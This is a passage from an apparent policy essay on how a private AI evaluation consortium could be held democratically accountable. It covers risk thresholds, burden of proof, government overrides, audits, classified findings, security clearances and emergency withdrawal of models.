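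What to test is also a political choice. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A consortium full of specialists in hacking and biological weapons could easily make that mistake. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that the public interest has no universal definition, which makes it more important who decides and how they account for their decisions.

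The objection is weaker if elected politicians would not otherwise make these choices in a way that voters can follow. According to Austin, Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. The morning after the companies signed the Joint Commitment, the chair of the FTC revealed that his agency had been investigating several of them for weeks. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relationship with those companies. Congress voted on none of this. Voters choose a president every four years based on dozens of issues, so a body that answers to the president answers only loosely to the public on AI.

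### Goals from politicians, findings from evaluators

Defenders of a consortium reply that it would only judge whether a model meets goals that elected politicians set. Britain runs monetary policy this way, with the government setting the inflation target and the Bank of England choosing the interest rate. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* describes a similar division for AI, in which a private body updates the tests and the government makes the final decision on what becomes binding.

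This reply depends on politicians setting the goals, which they have mostly avoided. In November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable. But the first of the ten gaps it found in British policy was that nobody had defined which harms and risks were acceptable. If a statute merely told a consortium to prevent "unreasonable risk", the consortium would have to make that political choice itself.

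#### A model that helps both medicine and terrorism

Suppose a new model would speed up drug discovery but make a biological attack slightly more likely. Evaluators could ask 1,000 people without laboratory training to try to grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, using the model and the internet. Another 1,000 untrained people would try with only the internet. If 14% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the model has raised the success rate by four percentage points. Another team could check this technical finding by repeating the experiment.

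To work out the chance of an attack from that finding, someone has to estimate how many people would try and how many the police would catch first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. It is hard to estimate from that interest how many would try. The benefits are uncertain too. The committee cites estimates that AI in general could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth.

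Let *B* be the number of lives that the new medicines would save each year, *p* the increase in the yearly chance of an attack, and *D* the deaths an attack would cause. A government that counts all deaths equally should allow the release if

*B* > *p* × *D*

If *B* is 3,000, *p* is 0.02 percentage points and *D* is 5 million, the model would cost 1,000 lives a year on average and save three times as many. But many people think that a disaster killing millions at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a society might not recover from it. If each death in a disaster counts *k* times as much, the condition becomes

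*B* > *k* × *p* × *D*

and the release is wrong if *k* is above 3. Experts can estimate *B*, *p* and *D*, however roughly, but no experiment can measure *k*. That is where the value judgement begins.

Politicians are unlikely to announce a value for *k*, but they could set a limit before anyone knows which company will exceed it. Suppose the law forbids the general release of a model that raises the success rate by more than three percentage points. Even with 2,000 volunteers, a measured rise of four points is consistent with a true rise of anywhere from about one to seven. The model therefore fails if the developer has to prove it safe, but passes if the evaluators have to prove it dangerous. Deciding who bears the burden of proof is as much a value judgement as setting the limit, so the legislature should do both.

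The consortium would then have no discretion to weigh the medicines against the risk. The developer could add safeguards and try again, or ask to supply the model only to approved research laboratories, which might preserve most of the medical benefit. If the government still thought a general release worthwhile, it could overrule the consortium.

The evaluators would still have some influence over the result, for example by deciding how long to give the volunteers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest following a rule from medical research and writing down, before the trial, what counts as a pass.

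### Ways to hold the body to account

A consortium would need several instruments of accountability, because none of them catches every kind of failure.

| Instrument | Who uses it | What it can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court review | Mostly developers | Cancel a decision | Judges rarely second-guess technical findings |
| Published reasons | Anyone | Damage the body's reputation | No direct penalty |
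| Reports to the legislature | Elected members | Lead to new limits or a new law | Members have little time or expertise |
| Outside audit | A public audit office or rival evaluators | Expose poor testing or waste | Few auditors understand the work |
| Public seats | Governors from outside the industry | Influence rules before they are final | Other governors can outvote them |
| Expiry date | The legislature | End the mandate | Deadlock can end it by accident |
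| Open override | A named official | Reverse one decision | Political pressure on the official |

Court review mostly corrects decisions that are too strict. A developer that loses months of sales has the money and the motive to sue. If the consortium wrongly approves a model, each member of the public bears only a small extra risk, and American courts usually require a concrete injury to hear a case. A board that feared lawsuits would therefore lean towards approval. Another drawback, according to the Cato Institute (2026), is that close public supervision brings the appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. A short deadline for appeals would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

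Published reasons can help correct leniency, as long as the body also explains its decisions not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to record those decisions and somebody to review them. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a related device from banking. A public index would track how fast AI abilities were growing, and the coordinating agency would have to respond to it publicly but could still choose not to tighten safeguards.

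Reviewers should judge a decision by what the board knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that when only bad outcomes are punished, people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A supervisor could similarly protect itself by refusing every difficult model.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes reserving board seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments, and protecting funding for tests of how models affect rights such as privacy. This would widen the range of questions the board considers, but a few people from advocacy groups cannot represent a whole population. A citizens' assembly, usually made up of ordinary people chosen by lot and given time to question experts, might represent it better. Tech Policy Press' *Toward representative AI governance* cites the Snohomish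 Civic Assembly on AI as a recent American example. An assembly could not check a laboratory result, but it could advise legislators on how much risk to accept in order to get new medicines sooner, a question on which experts have no special authority.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the mandate, perhaps every ten years. But Congress often fails to renew laws that most members support, and a minority in the Senate could end supervision by blocking a vote. It would be safer if expiry ended only the body's power to write new rules. Existing tests and limits would then continue until Congress voted to renew or abolish them.

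### An override that officials have to use openly

If acceptable risk is a political question, an elected government should be able to overrule the consortium. The Bank of England Act 1998 is a useful model. In extreme economic circumstances the British Treasury can direct the Bank on monetary policy, but it has to put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and cannot last longer than three months. The Treasury did not use this power in the Act's first 25 years, which included a major banking crisis and a pandemic.

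An override for AI could work similarly. A named official would publish the reasons, the order would cover one model, and it would expire unless the legislature confirmed it. The evaluators' finding would stay on the record. After *Slaughter* the president could dismiss an American official who refused to sign, but that matters less here, because the override is meant to be political. An override lets a government give direction openly, which leaves it less excuse for interfering in secret.

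Expiry would not help with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. For those, the legislature should have to approve the override before it takes effect.

If the government never overrides the consortium, it may be because the government respects the consortium, or because the consortium softens its decisions to avoid being publicly overruled. Outside auditors could find out which by comparing the evaluators' draft findings with the final ones, so the consortium should keep both.

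### A body that publishes judgements but cannot stop anything

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a much weaker institution that needs no mandate. It would ask AI developers, and the funds that invest in them, who inside the organisation can say no to a decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A satisfactory answer would include a named person, a date, a measurable number, and either a power to stop, which somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has used or tested one.

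The body would publish its verdict on each answer, with the organisation's response beside it. It would not test models or certify that they were safe. Its five to seven members would serve three-year terms, and none would come from an organisation it judges. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Developers and investors would pay into a common pool, and none could supply more than 20% of it, so the body would need at least five contributors. It would dissolve if no developer or fund had taken part after two years.

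One precedent for these consortia is Sweden's Council on Legislation, where senior judges publish opinions on whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes. The council cannot block a bill, but a government that ignores its opinion has to do so publicly.

The democratic objection hardly applies here, because the body would not decide how much risk anyone must accept. Politicians would also gain little by controlling it. But by the proposal's own standard, developers would answer to the body without facing consequences unless investors, customers or governments acted on its verdicts. A developer could also give excellent answers about who was in charge and still release a dangerous model. Three of the four people behind the proposal disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if developers adopted it.

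Rosenbacke and colleagues do not expect publication to be enough. They propose a second stage in which developers would sign contracts placing an independent supervisor inside each company. The supervisor could stop very large training runs, the release of especially capable models, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. These powers would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so that no company fell behind by going first. A developer facing an expensive stop could still leave the contract, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting supervision needs a statute.

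The body could still be useful after such a statute passed, because someone would have to check whether the consortium had named the people responsible for its own decisions. The same four requirements would work for that check.

### Secret findings

Secrecy for national security weakens most of these instruments, because judges, journalists and most legislators cannot assess reasons they are not allowed to read. Some secrecy is unavoidable. A report explaining how a model helped volunteers grow a virus could help a terrorist, and foreign spies would want everything the body knew about unreleased models.

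The Council on Foreign Relations article describes two risks. If security agencies take over, the body becomes a branch of the intelligence services without the usual protections. If the body avoids classified work, dangerous abilities may go unexamined until an adversary finds them. The article proposes sorting results from the first day into public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies would tell evaluators what it knew about real threats so that they could improve their tests, but the government would not write the tests. The article recommends setting these categories before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

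#### Clearances and classification

Evaluators who used secret intelligence would need clearances, which the executive branch grants and can withdraw. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and he resigned a week later. A president could put the same pressure on a consortium's staff, even if only the board could dismiss them.

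American courts offer limited help to people denied a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board reviewing federal employees' dismissals could not examine the merits of a clearance denial. The Court left some room for Congress to allow such review, so a statute could require written reasons and an appeal to a judge. An administration would probably argue that the Constitution gives the president final authority over clearances.

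Making clearances matter less would be more reliable. If most tests relied on published science, the body could continue most of its work after losing its cleared staff. A governor who lost a clearance should keep the seat and vote on everything that was not secret. The body should also publish the number of clearances that officials suspend, so that a sudden purge would be visible.

Classification could give officials control over what the body publishes. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, officials could classify only information that the government owned or controlled, or that was produced by or for the government. A private body's results from testing a developer's own model might therefore fall outside the order, which is an advantage over a government laboratory. But the body could lose that advantage if it built secret intelligence into its tests, because the results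 might reveal that intelligence. It should run a separate set of tests without secret material and publish those results on schedule.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that classification should cover the content of a record but never its existence. They would apply this rule to military AI programmes too, where legislatures could make funding depend on compliance. The public might then learn that evaluators had warned about a system and that a named official had overruled them, without learning what the system could do.

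#### Emergency powers

No government is likely to wait for a private board if it believes a model is helping someone attack a power grid. Even Mehta, who wants independent working groups to respond to dangerous findings, would send the most extreme cases to the National Security Council, which the president chairs.

Emergency powers are easier to accept if they end quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. A statute could apply the same idea to officials by letting them withdraw a model for perhaps 14 days, with notice to Congress and the consortium. In the US it would be safer for a judge to decide on any extension, because giving a private body a veto over a security order would invite a constitutional challenge. During the 14 days, the consortium's evaluators could test the officials' reasons for the withdrawal and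 report to the judge, in secret if necessary.

Officials could avoid all of this by using a different law. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that no new framework will matter if the administration keeps the export-control power it used as a "kill switch" on Anthropic's models in June. The main export-control statute, from 2018, exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. Congress would therefore have to make the emergency procedure the only way to withdraw a model from American users, and amend the export-control law to match. The government could still stop foreign sales on security grounds, though such an order in June led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone.
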